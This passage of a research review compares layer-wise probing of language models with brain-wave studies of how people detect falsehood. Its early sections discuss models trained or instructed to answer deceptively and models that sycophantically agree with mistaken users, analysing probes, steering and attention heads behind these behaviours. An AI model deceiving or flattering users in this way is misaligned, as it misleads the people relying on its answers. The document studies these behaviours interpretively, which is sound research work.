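The second probe was also trained on about 700 trials, including rival trials labelled with the truth, while the first was trained on about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare the probes with equal amounts of data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. The result still shows that a weighted sum can recover the true bit at the final layer of a model that always answers rivals falsely. This is evidence against the idea that later layers must erase the truth to produce a false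 answer.

### The better readout was the weaker lever

To test whether these directions affect the output, Jayabahu added multiples of each to the hidden state at the last token of rival prompts. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, adding the direction from both kinds of trial at layer 32 varied the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% when the bit was 1. Adding the ally-trained direction varied it between 16% and 93%.

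Pushing the reward-trained Gemma along the first of these directions made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the push was 1.35 times as long as a typical hidden state. In a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, a push along the ally-trained direction, about as long as a typical hidden state, made every answer truthful when the bit was 1. An equally long push along the other direction changed no answers, and doubling that push made 57% truthful.

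So the direction that best separates true claims from false ones has less effect on the answer. Marks and Tegmark found a similar gap between two directions that classified claims about equally well. In the invented example, only the ally-trained direction contains the answer component, which later layers can convert directly into a word. The model may also have computed its reply by layer 32, and changing the truth value there would then be too late to affect it.

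The experiment is also ambiguous because Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial, whatever the bit. A vector that simply favours the answer "1" makes the model look honest when the bit is 1 and deceptive when it is 0. Removing a direction was inconclusive too, because a newly trained probe could still read the bit perfectly afterwards. The model's unchanged behaviour is therefore no evidence that it ignores the truth.

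### False answers on instruction

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, studied facts that the model has to recall. They asked models to label simple statements "True" or "False", with a system prompt that told the model to be honest, told it to be deceptive, or did neither. Probes for the instructed answer were most accurate around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B with all three kinds of prompt.

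Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers switch the output word, though they acknowledge that probes can't prove this. The inference is also weak because, under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe that predicts that answer gives an equally accurate truth probe. They also trained a separate probe for each of the three kinds of prompt, so their curves don't show that one direction keeps its meaning across them.

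Models also don't always give the answer they're instructed to give. With the deceptive prompt, Llama's answers matched the truth for only 10% of plain statements, down from 97% with the honest prompt. But Gemma's answers still matched the truth for 44% of negated statements, which is close to chance.

Their other analysis points to an earlier change. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. In Llama, the features under honest and deceptive instructions diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15, while those under honest and neutral instructions stayed similar. Some of this divergence may reflect the wording of the instructions, but the result suggests that the instruction already affects processing in the middle layers, and that the model need not settle on an honest answer first and reverse it near the end.

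### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, raises the same question without an instruction to lie. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong user opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions. Seven models then chose the user's answer 64% of the time on average. The user's claimed expertise made little difference.

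In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed no strong preference in layers 1 to 10. Between layers 16 and 19, the model came to favour the correct answer if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer if it did. Despite the paper's title, the correct answer never took a strong lead when the prompt contained an opinion. The opinion seems to have kept the model from forming a strong preference for the correct answer, at least one that the lens can detect.

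The patching experiment by Wang and colleagues doesn't settle whether later layers can override a truth already present. They swapped Llama's hidden states at layer 32, the last layer, and this changed how often the model agreed with the user. But a hidden state at that layer feeds directly into the output step, so the experiment can't show where the change began.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a better control in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They selected questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user suggested a wrong answer. In a third version, they left out the user's opinion and swapped the letters of two options, so the correct letter changed for a legitimate reason.

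They then copied the state at the last token from the original question into each of the other versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying had almost no effect on the version with exchanged letters before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. In the version with the opinion, copying began to restore the original answer around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token about five layers before retrieval starts, and then steers retrieval towards the wrong option.

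A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carries this information. Probes on their outputs identified the user's answer much better than the correct one. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary questions, though the signal was spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma. The heads do more than copy a letter, because eight of the ten most influential ones were the same when the user only described the answer, for instance as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen.

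When the user instead replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without proposing an alternative, only four of the top ten heads were the same. Several of the others carried the model's original, correct answer, and restoring their earlier outputs made that answer more likely again. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer. This is closer to a real override, because the model had already given that answer in its previous turn.

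Other evidence suggests that sycophancy shares mechanisms with useful behaviour. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an intervention that greatly reduced sycophancy but also made models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Models may simply give too much weight to a user's claim as evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found the strongest steering effects around layer 20 in three open models, although its criterion for choosing layers picked 12, 13 and 15.

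### Detecting the error and agreeing anyway

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophantic models register the user's error. The evidence covers twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between true and false statements, then by how much it differed between correct and incorrect user opinions. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads.

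Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts went from 69% to 70%. This is good evidence that the heads help keep the model from agreeing with false opinions. But the increase comes mainly from cases where the model would otherwise have disagreed with the user, so it doesn't show that the error signal was present and overruled in the 28% of cases where the model already agreed.

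Pandey takes the steady accuracy to mean that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. If so, they can't be the only place where the model detects false statements, since it judges facts equally well without them. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 50% both with and without the heads, which would be no better than guessing on true-or-false questions, so its steady accuracy may not show that its knowledge was unaffected.

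Training can change the behaviour without removing the shared heads. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer training on top. It agreed with false opinions 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1-70B, but the overlap between the two rankings fell only from 79% to 71%.

A more direct test would compare false opinions that the model accepts with equally difficult ones that it rejects. If the error signal is equally strong in both groups, something else must outweigh it when the model agrees. If the signal is weaker when the model agrees, the model agrees at least partly because it fails to detect the error.

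### Replacing a judgment or adding an answer beside it

Later layers sometimes override a correct answer that earlier layers favoured. *TRACE* (2026) shows 15 models in which a truthful answer gains support in the middle layers, often with a probability above 80%, before the final layer reverts to a false one. But in Gemma-3-4B the truthful answer never clearly leads, and in Gemma-3-27B it does so only in the first layers. *TRACE* also cites earlier work by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, who gave models examples with false labels. Intermediate layers favoured the right label until attention heads in later layers copied the wrong one.

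Even when the true answer loses probability in later layers, the model may not have discarded it. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so an answer's probability can fall just because another answer's logit rises. With two possible answers, if the true one's logit stays at 3 while the false one's rises from 1 to 5, the true answer's probability falls from 88% to 12%.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests whether later layers can override a truth already present, using 25 prompts that Minerva-7B answered falsely although the true answer was readable with the Jacobian lens. Removing the false word's direction from the hidden states restored the true answer on 11 prompts, so on those the true answer was evidently still available but weaker than the false one. Removing the direction that a linear probe used to detect falsehood did not restore the true answer on any of the 25.

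If later layers erase the truth instead, the accuracy of a probe trained on both honest and deceptive trials should fall to chance in those layers. The test should use claims whose truth the model has to infer, so that the probe can't succeed by reading an answer copied from the prompt.

It is harder to tell whether a direction that survives holds the truth or the answer. In the ally and rival game, pushing the same direction on both kinds of trial could separate them:

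| What the push raises towards 1 | Effect on answers to allies | Effect on answers to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| The truth value, before the model applies the ally-or-rival rule | More often 1 | More often 0 |
| The prescribed answer | More often 1 | More often 1 |

Jayabahu's steering runs used only rival trials. In the instructed Gemma at layer 32, pushing either direction towards 1 generally made the answer "1" more common when the bit was 1. This is what should happen if the push changes the model's answer. If the model reads the truth at that point and then reverses it, the push should make "1" less common. Repeating the push on both ally and rival trials, from the early layers upward, could show whether the two groups move in opposite directions at some depth. If they do, the model uses the truth to construct its false answer.

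## What brain-wave studies show about when people notice falsehood

A person who reads "A robin is a truck" might react to the odd pairing of "robin" and "truck" or to the falsehood of the whole sentence. Psychologists have tried to separate these reactions since the early 1980s. A button press comes too late to show which happens first, but electrical activity in the brain changes within a few hundred milliseconds after a word appears. Researchers have used these changes to test whether people notice a false statement later than a senseless one, and a failed inference later still.

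### From single words to an average brain response

Electrodes on the scalp pick up voltages from large groups of neurons that are active at the same time. This recording, the electroencephalogram or EEG, changes by only a few microvolts (millionths of a volt) in response to a word, which is too little to see among all the other activity. Researchers therefore present many sentences of the same kind, line up the recordings at the moment the critical word appears, and average them. The average is the event-related potential, or ERP. If trial $i$ contains the response $s(t)$ and unrelated activity $n_i(t)$, then

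$$\text{ERP}(t) = s(t) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i(t)$$

The unrelated activity is positive on some trials and negative on others, so averaging $N$ trials divides its typical size by $\sqrt{N}$. If it is 20 microvolts on one trial, averaging 40 trials leaves about 3, and averaging those results over 12 people leaves less than 1.

Kutas and Hillyard (1980), in *Reading Senseless Sentences*, used this method to discover the N400. Their volunteers silently read 160 seven-word sentences at one word per second, and a quarter of them ended in a word that made no sense. Some endings were moderately odd, as in "He took a sip from the waterfall", and others were stranger, as in "He took a sip from the transmitter". The voltage became more negative after a senseless ending than after a normal one, starting about 250 ms after the word appeared, and the difference peaked near 400 ms. All 12 people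 who read the stranger endings showed this difference.

The N400 is not a general response to surprise. When the last word of a sentence made sense but appeared in larger letters, Kutas and Hillyard found a series of positive waves instead of an N400. The N400 also doesn't require an anomaly. In *Going the Extra Mile*, Brothers, Wlotko and colleagues (2020) had people read sentences such as "James unlocked the door". Other versions replaced "door" with "laptop" or "gardener". Unlocking a laptop makes sense, but "laptop" still produced a larger N400 than "door", which readers were more likely to expect.

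The P600 is a positive voltage from about 600 ms, strongest towards the back of the head. Researchers first associated it with grammatical errors, then also found it for well-formed sentences with impossible meanings, such as "Every morning for breakfast the eggs would eat". It doesn't follow every anomaly. In the experiments by Brothers and colleagues, "James unlocked the gardener" produced no P600 on its own, but similar anomalies in longer passages did. They propose that readers first need a mental picture of the situation, and that the P600 arises when a word can't be fitted into it.

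The timing of ERPs therefore needs to be interpreted with care. In Kutas and Hillyard's data, the stranger endings produced a larger N400 than the moderately odd ones, but it peaked at nearly the same time (391 ms versus 397 ms). The N400 seems to peak at about the same time whatever causes it, so two problems that both enlarge it may take different amounts of time to detect. Averaging across trials also hides responses whose timing varies, because a response that comes at 500 ms on some trials and 900 ms on others becomes a low, wide bump.

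### False statements and mismatched words

In the best-known comparison of falsehood with nonsense, from 2004, Dutch volunteers read that Dutch trains were yellow, white or sour. Dutch people know that the trains are yellow, so "white" makes sense but is false, whereas "sour" doesn't apply to trains at all. Both words enlarged the N400, starting at around 300 ms. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* notes that the effect was larger for "sour" and that the two problems produced activity in different frequency bands of the EEG.

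Dutch readers associate Dutch trains more strongly with "yellow" than with "white". The N400 might reflect that association, in which case it would appear even if the sentence were true. This result may therefore not be evidence that people notice a falsehood as quickly as nonsense.

Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, had already used negation to separate the two possibilities. Their volunteers read simple sentences in parts, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", and pressed a button to indicate whether each was true. The design gives four kinds of sentence:

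| Sentence | Truth | Do the nouns match? | Negativity at 250–450 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird. | True | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is a vehicle. | False | No | Larger |
| A sparrow is not a bird. | False | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is not a vehicle. | True | No | Larger |

The brain response depended on whether the nouns matched, much like the early-layer probes that got negated city claims backwards. Fischler and colleagues concluded that people first process "A sparrow is a vehicle" and only then apply the "not". People in such tasks usually take longer to accept a true negated sentence than to reject a false one, which fits this idea. Many later studies found the same reversal in the N400, according to *Disentangling inhibition and prediction in negation processing* (2024).

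Readers may have had too little time to process the negation. *Dogs Cannot Bark* points out that Fischler's volunteers had less than a second to evaluate each sentence. To test whether extra time helps, *Negation and the N400* (2018) moved the negation to the front, as in "It is not true that ladybirds are stripy". Words that conflicted with world knowledge or made no sense still produced a larger N400 than correct words, with or without "not" in the sentence.

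"Stripy" is a false description of ladybirds, just as "white" is of Dutch trains. But "stripy" enlarged the N400 even when negation made the whole statement true. So the early response to "white" is weak evidence that readers had judged the statement false by 300 or 400 ms.

### When "not" is a natural thing to say

Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, objected that hardly anyone would say "A robin is not a tree". People normally use "not" to reject something that someone might have believed. They therefore asked 30 students to rate sentences for truth and naturalness, and selected 120 sets in which the true negated version sounded natural and 120 in which it didn't. Other students then read the sentences silently, without having to judge their truth. The naturalness scores below are averages for each kind of sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5:

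| Beginning | True ending | False ending | Naturalness of true version | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving is very… | safe | dangerous | 4.0 | Larger for false |
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very… | dangerous | safe | 3.9 | Larger for false |
| Bulletproof vests are very… | safe | dangerous | 4.0 | Larger for false |
| Bulletproof vests aren't very… | dangerous | safe | 1.9 | No reliable difference |

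In the second row, the false ending produced the larger N400, and negation did not measurably change the size of the effect. If readers always ignored "not" at first, the true ending would have produced the larger N400. Readers had evidently taken the "not" into account by 300–450 ms after the critical word.

In the fourth row, the true and false endings produced similar responses, whereas Fischler and colleagues found a reversal. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suggest that word association may explain part of the difference, because "bird" is much more closely associated with "robin" than "tree" is, while "safe" and "dangerous" are both related to bulletproof vests. They accept that people may sometimes process negation in two stages.

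The scuba-diving result has another explanation. Many readers would expect "dangerous" after "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very". They could have used the negation to form this expectation before the next word appeared, so the N400 might show only that "safe" was unexpected. That would still mean readers use "not" quickly, but it wouldn't show how soon they recognise a false statement.

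Spychalska, Haase and Werning (2025), in *To predict or not to predict*, varied predictability and truth separately in five ERP experiments. People compared sentences with pictures, which left either one likely ending or several. When one ending was highly predictable, false sentences produced a larger N400 than true ones. When several endings were possible, true sentences produced the larger N400. Both results held with and without negation.

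A signal of falsehood shouldn't reverse just because the ending becomes harder to predict. Predictability alone doesn't easily explain the reversal either, since there is no obvious reason a false word should then be easier to process than a true one. But the experiments show that the direction of the truth effect depends on the context rather than on whether the sentence contains "not".

Work at Lund University points the same way. *Predictability effects in the processing of negation* (Farshchi and Paradis, 2025) reports that the N400 was smaller the more strongly the context led readers to expect a negated adjective. Its unsuitable adjectives made no sense in context, such as "commercial" in place of "awake", so word association could explain part of the effect. *The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts* (Farshchi, 2026) therefore used opposites.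 If a patient is described as deeply asleep after surgery, "the patient was not awake" is true and "the patient was not asleep" is false.

In preliminary results from 15 people, the false version produced a larger N400 than the true one. Simple association is an unlikely cause, because "asleep" is at least as closely related to the scene as "awake". But "awake" was also the predictable word, and predictability clearly mattered, because true endings produced a larger N400 in a less predictable context. The study didn't test false endings in the less predictable context, where Spychalska and colleagues found that the effect of truth reversed.

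Some studies find no sign that people use negation this early, even when it is informative. In *Informative Use of Negation*, people guessed the meanings of invented words, a task in which it is useful to learn what a word does not mean, yet "not" did not affect the N400. In *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality*, which used spoken sentences, unsuitable words produced an N400 followed by a P600 when the sentence had no negation. In sentences with "not", unsuitable words produced no N400 and differed from suitable ones only in a later positive wave.

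### Whether people check truth without being asked

None of these N400 effects follows the truth of a sentence in every context. *Validating the truth of propositions* (Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues, 2013) reports a later brain response that does follow truth, but only under some conditions. Volunteers read short true and false sentences, half of them with a negation. The word "true" or "false" then appeared, and they had to respond to it. Other tasks, mixed in among these trials, put people in one of two frames of mind. One group regularly had to decide whether sentences were true, while the other only had to compare sentences.

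In the group that judged truth, false sentences produced a more negative voltage than true ones from 500 to 1,000 ms after the last word. This group also responded more easily to "true" after a true sentence and to "false" after a false one. The other group showed neither effect. Mismatched nouns enlarged the N400 in both groups.

Half of the true sentences and half of the false ones contained a negation, so mismatched nouns can't explain the late effect. The late effect is therefore better evidence of a truth judgement than the N400 in the train experiment. It could still reflect people preparing a verdict rather than reaching one, since the people who showed it had to give verdicts on other trials.

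Wiswede and colleagues conclude that people process word meanings automatically but check truth only if the task encourages it. This qualifies a 2009 study by Richter and colleagues, in which people judged the spelling of a sentence's last word and found it easier to answer "correct" when the sentence was true. Repeatedly answering "correct" or "wrong" may have encouraged them to evaluate the sentences. The study also had no negated sentences, so the result could reflect how well the words matched rather than whether the sentence was true.

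### Separating word association from plausibility

A false statement can also contain a word that suits its surroundings. Delogu, Aurnhammer and colleagues (2025), in *On the biphasic nature of the N400-P600 complex underlying language comprehension*, used this to vary association and plausibility independently. In their experiment at Saarland University, 28 people read pairs of German sentences. In one set, the second sentence began "Before long, he opened the", and the critical word came next. The ratings are averages over all 100 sets, on a scale from 1 to 7:

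| First sentence | Critical word | Association | Plausibility | N400 | P600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markus sat down in the restaurant. | menu | 6.5 | 6.4 | Smaller | Smaller |
| Markus left the restaurant. | menu | 6.5 | 2.0 | Smaller | Larger |
| Markus left the restaurant. | house door | 1.7 | 5.0 | Larger | Smaller |
| Markus sat down in the restaurant. | house door | 1.7 | 2.1 | Larger | Larger |

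Between 300 and 500 ms, unrelated words produced a brain response about 2.2 microvolts more negative than related words did, and plausibility had no reliable effect. Between 600 and 1,000 ms, the response to implausible words was about 1.2 microvolts more positive than the response to plausible ones. The response therefore reflected word association first and plausibility later.

The second row is the most relevant for timing. "Menu" suits the sentence and the topic and conflicts only with what leaving a restaurant implies. The effect of this inferential violation appeared around 600 ms, whereas the N400 for senseless words begins at 250 to 300 ms.

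Predictability can't easily explain the missing N400. When other people completed the sentences, they supplied the related word 50% of the time in the first condition but only 4% of the time in the second. A drop that large would normally enlarge the N400. The study could have missed a small effect, though, because each person contributed only about 18 usable trials per condition.

Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker tested similar sentences in their 2019 paper, *Event-related potentials index lexical retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) during language comprehension*. When the character left a restaurant in the first sentence, "menu" again produced a P600 without an N400. When the character entered an apartment instead, "menu" was both unrelated and implausible, but it produced only an N400.

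The missing P600 may be a measurement artifact. Voltages from simultaneous processes add up at the scalp, so if a lingering N400 contributes −1.5 microvolts at 700 ms and a P600 contributes +1.5, the electrode records no difference. In the 2025 experiment, the P600 was visible for words that were both unrelated and implausible. Delogu and colleagues attribute this to the task, because they asked comprehension questions, whereas the 2019 experiment asked for plausibility judgements. They didn't compare the two tasks within one experiment, so their explanation is still a guess.

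### Broken causal links and invalid conclusions

Other inferential violations do affect the N400. In *Establishing Causal Coherence across Sentences* (Kuperberg, Paczynski and Ditman, 2011), people read three-sentence stories and judged how well the sentences fitted together. The last sentence was closely related to the others by cause and effect, somewhat related, or unrelated. A statistical measure of how words occur together in texts was the same for all three kinds of story, so word association should not have differed much. The critical words still produced the largest N400 in the causally unrelated stories.

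*The Processing of Causal and Hierarchical Relations in Semantic Memory* gives an example of such a break, in which Jill tans well and puts on sunscreen but then has sunburn. Readers have to know what sunscreen does to notice the problem, because the words "sunscreen" and "sunburn" are associated. According to Davenport and Coulson (2012), two earlier studies found that causal relatedness affected only the N400, while a third found a P600 but did not separate causal relatedness from word association.

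These results are hard to reconcile with the restaurant experiments. Matching how often words occur together doesn't make them equally predictable, so a coherent story may have led readers to expect "sunburn" while an incoherent one didn't. That could produce an early N400 effect even if readers hadn't yet judged the story incoherent. But predictability also differed in the restaurant sentences, where the N400 hardly changed.

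Formal arguments produce yet another pattern. *Aristotle Meets Zeno* describes an experiment on modus ponens, the rule that if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q must be true. Valid conclusions produced a larger P3b than invalid ones. The P3b belongs to the P300 family of positive waves, which usually appear about 300 to 600 ms after an event. The experimenters interpreted the larger P3b as a sign that the conclusion met an expectation, which would mean that people had already inferred it from the premises.

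A later experiment compared rules that have many exceptions with rules that have few. "If you strike a match, it lights" has many, since the match may be wet or broken. Rules with many exceptions produced a smaller P3b and a larger N200, an earlier negative wave. This fits the idea that people form an expectation from the premises and hold it less firmly when they can think of exceptions.

*Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* notes that invalid conclusions produced no N400, and criticises some of the experiments for using abstract material without content. With such material, a missing N400 gives little evidence about how quickly people notice that a conclusion is invalid, since the N400 responds mainly to the meanings of words. *FN400 amplitudes reveal the differentiation of semantic inferences* used conclusions about familiar categories. Brain responses to conclusions that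 didn't follow from the premise differed from responses to valid ones between 250 and 400 ms. This is about as early as the response to a senseless word.

*Aristotle Meets Zeno* also describes a study that found much later effects. Brain waves during reasoning tasks differed from those during a baseline task between 600 and 700 ms and again between 2,500 and 3,000 ms. This difference appeared for both valid and invalid arguments, so it indicates when people were reasoning but not when they noticed an invalid conclusion.

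These experiments show that inferential violations produce different ERPs from anomalies, but they don't establish that people always detect inferential violations later than anomalies. ERP studies measure time from when the critical word appears, and by then a reader may have finished much of the inference. None of these experiments used sums, but the same would apply to "37 + 15 = 51". Someone who has already reached 52 at the equals sign only has to compare two numbers, so the ERP to "51" would not measure how long the addition took.

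Researchers could measure the inference itself by varying the delay between the last premise and the conclusion. If people need time to draw the inference, a short delay should postpone or weaken the brain's response to a wrong conclusion. With a long delay, the response should come as early as it does when a statement contradicts a fact they know by heart.

### Whether the N400 reflects retrieval or integration

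Even a well-controlled difference at 400 ms can mean two things. On the *retrieval* account, the N400 reflects the effort of getting a word's meaning from memory, which is easier if the context has already brought related ideas to mind. On the *integration* account, it reflects the effort of combining that meaning with the rest of the sentence and with what the reader knows. A third, hybrid account holds that it reflects both. The main findings look different under the first two:

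| Finding | Retrieval account | Integration account |
|---|---|---|
| "White" enlarges the N400 after "Dutch trains" | "White" is harder to retrieve than "yellow" | "White" is harder to reconcile with what the reader knows |
| "Vehicle" enlarges the N400 after "A sparrow is not a" | "Sparrow" doesn't bring vehicles to mind | The reader first combines the words without "not" |
| "Menu" produces only a P600 after someone leaves a restaurant | "Restaurant" makes "menu" easy to retrieve, and the conflict appears only later | "Menu" is hard to integrate and should have enlarged the N400 |

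Whether the N400 reflects integration or retrieval changes the estimate of when people notice a falsehood by about 300 ms. If it reflects integration, readers begin to register the problem with white trains at around 300 ms. If it reflects retrieval, that early difference is not evidence of noticing, and readers register the conflict with what they know only with the P600. In that case, people might even notice anomalies and inferential violations at the same time, and an anomaly would have an additional early effect only because its word is harder to retrieve.

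Hagoort, whose group ran the train experiment, is a prominent defender of integration. In *Semantic Unification*, he, Baggio and Willems argue that people assemble word meanings into a larger meaning within 500 ms. They point out that world knowledge, information about the speaker, accompanying images and earlier sentences all affect this process immediately. It would be odd for so many kinds of information to influence the N400 if the brain were only looking up a word.

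The best evidence against this view comes from sentences that are plainly impossible but contain closely related words. *A Neurocomputational Model of the N400 and the P600 in Language Processing* (2016) discusses a Dutch sentence that means "the javelin threw the athletes". Its last word, "thrown", is hard to integrate, yet it produced a P600 and no increase in the N400. On the retrieval account, the N400 did not increase because "javelin" and "athletes" already suggest throwing.

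Some researchers reply that readers build two interpretations in parallel. One relies on what usually happens, so athletes throw a javelin, and the other follows the grammar. The P600, they say, appears when the two conflict. But this reply doesn't work for the restaurant sentences, which Delogu and colleagues designed to rule it out. No rearrangement of "he opened the menu" makes it plausible after the man has left the restaurant.

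The retrieval account therefore explains the restaurant and javelin results better, but only if context can do more than activate related words. "Safe" and "dangerous" are both related to scuba-diving, so a reader can expect "dangerous" after "isn't very" only by combining the negation with the rest of the sentence. Brothers and colleagues allow for this by treating the N400 as the retrieval of the features of a word's meaning that the reader has not already predicted from context. In this version, people integrate each word quickly enough to prepare for the next one, although the N400 doesn't measure that integration directly.

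A better test would use true and false endings that are equally unexpected and equally related to the context. If the false ones still produced a larger N400, retrieval would be a poor explanation for the difference, and 300 to 400 ms would be a reasonable estimate of when people begin to notice a falsehood. If responses to the two kinds of ending didn't differ until about 500 ms, the later estimate would be more credible.

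## How far layers can be compared with milliseconds

The brain processes a word over several hundred milliseconds, and a model processes a token through several dozen layers. Some researchers take this resemblance as a reason to study models with methods from brain research, which doesn't commit them to any view about brains. Others claim that layers correspond to stages of human processing, so that a signal in a late layer matches a slow response in a person. That claim needs much more evidence than borrowing the methods does.

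### Borrowed methods

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the probe to multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which a linear classifier decodes information from a brain scan. The smallest unit of such a scan typically averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers can read every number in an open model exactly, so the method suits models better than brains.

Temporal generalisation is a more recent borrowing from neuroscience, where researchers train a decoder on brain activity at one moment and test it at others to see whether the code has changed. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method across the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model tuned for Greek. Its sentences differed only in whether the verb of a relative clause came after its subject, the usual order, or before it.

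Probes trained on one layer between about 5 and 19 worked on many of the others. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 had a below-chance AUROC on early layers, which suggests that the code reverses. Its labels are weaker evidence of a reversal, because it labelled nearly all the sentences as usual (99.3% of the unusual ones and 98.0% of the usual ones), and a change in the scale of the inputs could cause that. Zacharopoulos and colleagues predict the same asymmetry in recordings of people reading the sentences, and researchers can test this prediction without deciding which layer matches which millisecond.

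### Bread and sunlight in Phi-2

*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) is the most direct search for a model's counterpart of the N400. The study used Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and 1,520 sentences built from one template. Half ended sensibly, as in "The baker near the school bakes bread," and half ended in a semantic anomaly, with "sunlight" in place of "bread."

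They trained a classifier at every layer to tell the two kinds apart, using five splits of the data. They applied a cluster test from EEG research, which finds runs of neighbouring layers with scores above chance and checks how often random sign flips produce a run as strong. Only layers 18 to 30, at 56% to 94% depth, passed. AUROC peaked at 0.723 at layer 22.

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou find the resemblance to the N400 suggestive because the signal is missing from the first layers and, according to some theories, people analyse a sentence's grammar before its meaning. They also warn that a shared latency doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism. They recorded no brain activity, so they are comparing a curve from one model with other researchers' results from other sentences.

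Even within the model, the onset at layer 18 is doubtful, because a cluster test evaluates the run of layers as a whole and doesn't establish where it begins. The repeated scores also come from overlapping splits of one set of sentences, whereas in EEG research they usually come from different people.

The bigger problem is that the classifier's input was a single number per sentence, the average of every entry in every token's hidden state. Phi-2's hidden states have 2,560 entries per token, so the input for an eight-token sentence is an average of 20,480 values. The two sentences about the baker differ only in the last word, so their hidden states are identical up to that point, and including them in the average dilutes any effect of the anomaly.

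An average can also miss a large change. Suppose an anomaly raises half of the entries by 1 and lowers the other half by 1. The average stays the same, but an ordinary probe, with a separate weight for each entry, could easily detect the change. The onset may therefore appear late because the average is an insensitive measure.

A second analysis in the paper hints at earlier differences. It uses the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the hidden states spread over. With $\lambda_i$ as the variance along direction $i$,

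$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Two directions with variances of 4 and 4 give a ratio of 2, while variances of 7 and 1 give 1.28. In layers 1 to 6, the anomalous sentences had the higher ratio, with the largest gap, 1.9, at layer 5. The two groups had the same ratio at layer 12. So their hidden states differed long before layer 18, though perhaps only because the groups use different words.

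That possibility would also undermine a stronger probe. In the examples printed in the paper, anomalous endings such as "sunlight", "gravity" and "moonlight" never appear as sensible endings. A probe with access to whole vectors might separate the sentences at layer 1 just by recognising those words. Swapping the endings of "The baker bakes bread" and "The lawyer drafts contracts" to make the anomalous sentences would prevent this, because each noun and verb would then appear equally often in sensible and anomalous sentences.

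Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of plain city claims from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers. The gap between that layer and layer 18, where the other probe detected anomalies such as a baker who bakes sunlight, is probably due more to differences between the probes than to models processing falsehood earlier than anomaly. The city probe has 4,096 weights, reads the activation at the full stop, and gets negated claims backwards at layer 4.

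### Matching layers to reading measures

Studies that include human data better support the claim of correspondence. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens and the tuned lens to calculate surprisal at every layer of 21 models, with 14 million to 66 billion parameters. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

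For each layer, they measured how much surprisal improved a prediction of people's responses to each word, beyond what the word's length and frequency and the two preceding words already predicted. The responses included gaze duration, self-paced reading (pressing a button to see the next word), the N400, and the Maze task, in which people choose the plausible continuation from two words. These are some of the logit-lens results, where higher numbers mean a better fit and only numbers within a row are comparable:

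| Human measure | 0–20% depth | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, Dundee corpus | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, experiment from 2007 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 23.2 | 27.7 |
| N400, experiment from 2012 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
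| N400, UCL corpus | 57.5 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 32.3 |
| Gaze duration, filler sentences | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 12.0 |

The first four rows fit the claim that faster responses match earlier layers. Gaze durations are around 200 ms, while the N400 peaks at about 400 ms. The last three rows show the opposite pattern. For the UCL corpus, the best fit to the N400 moves from the first fifth of the layers to the last fifth when the tuned lens replaces the logit lens, so that exception may be an artefact of the logit lens. In the 2012 experiment, the earliest layers fit best with both lenses.

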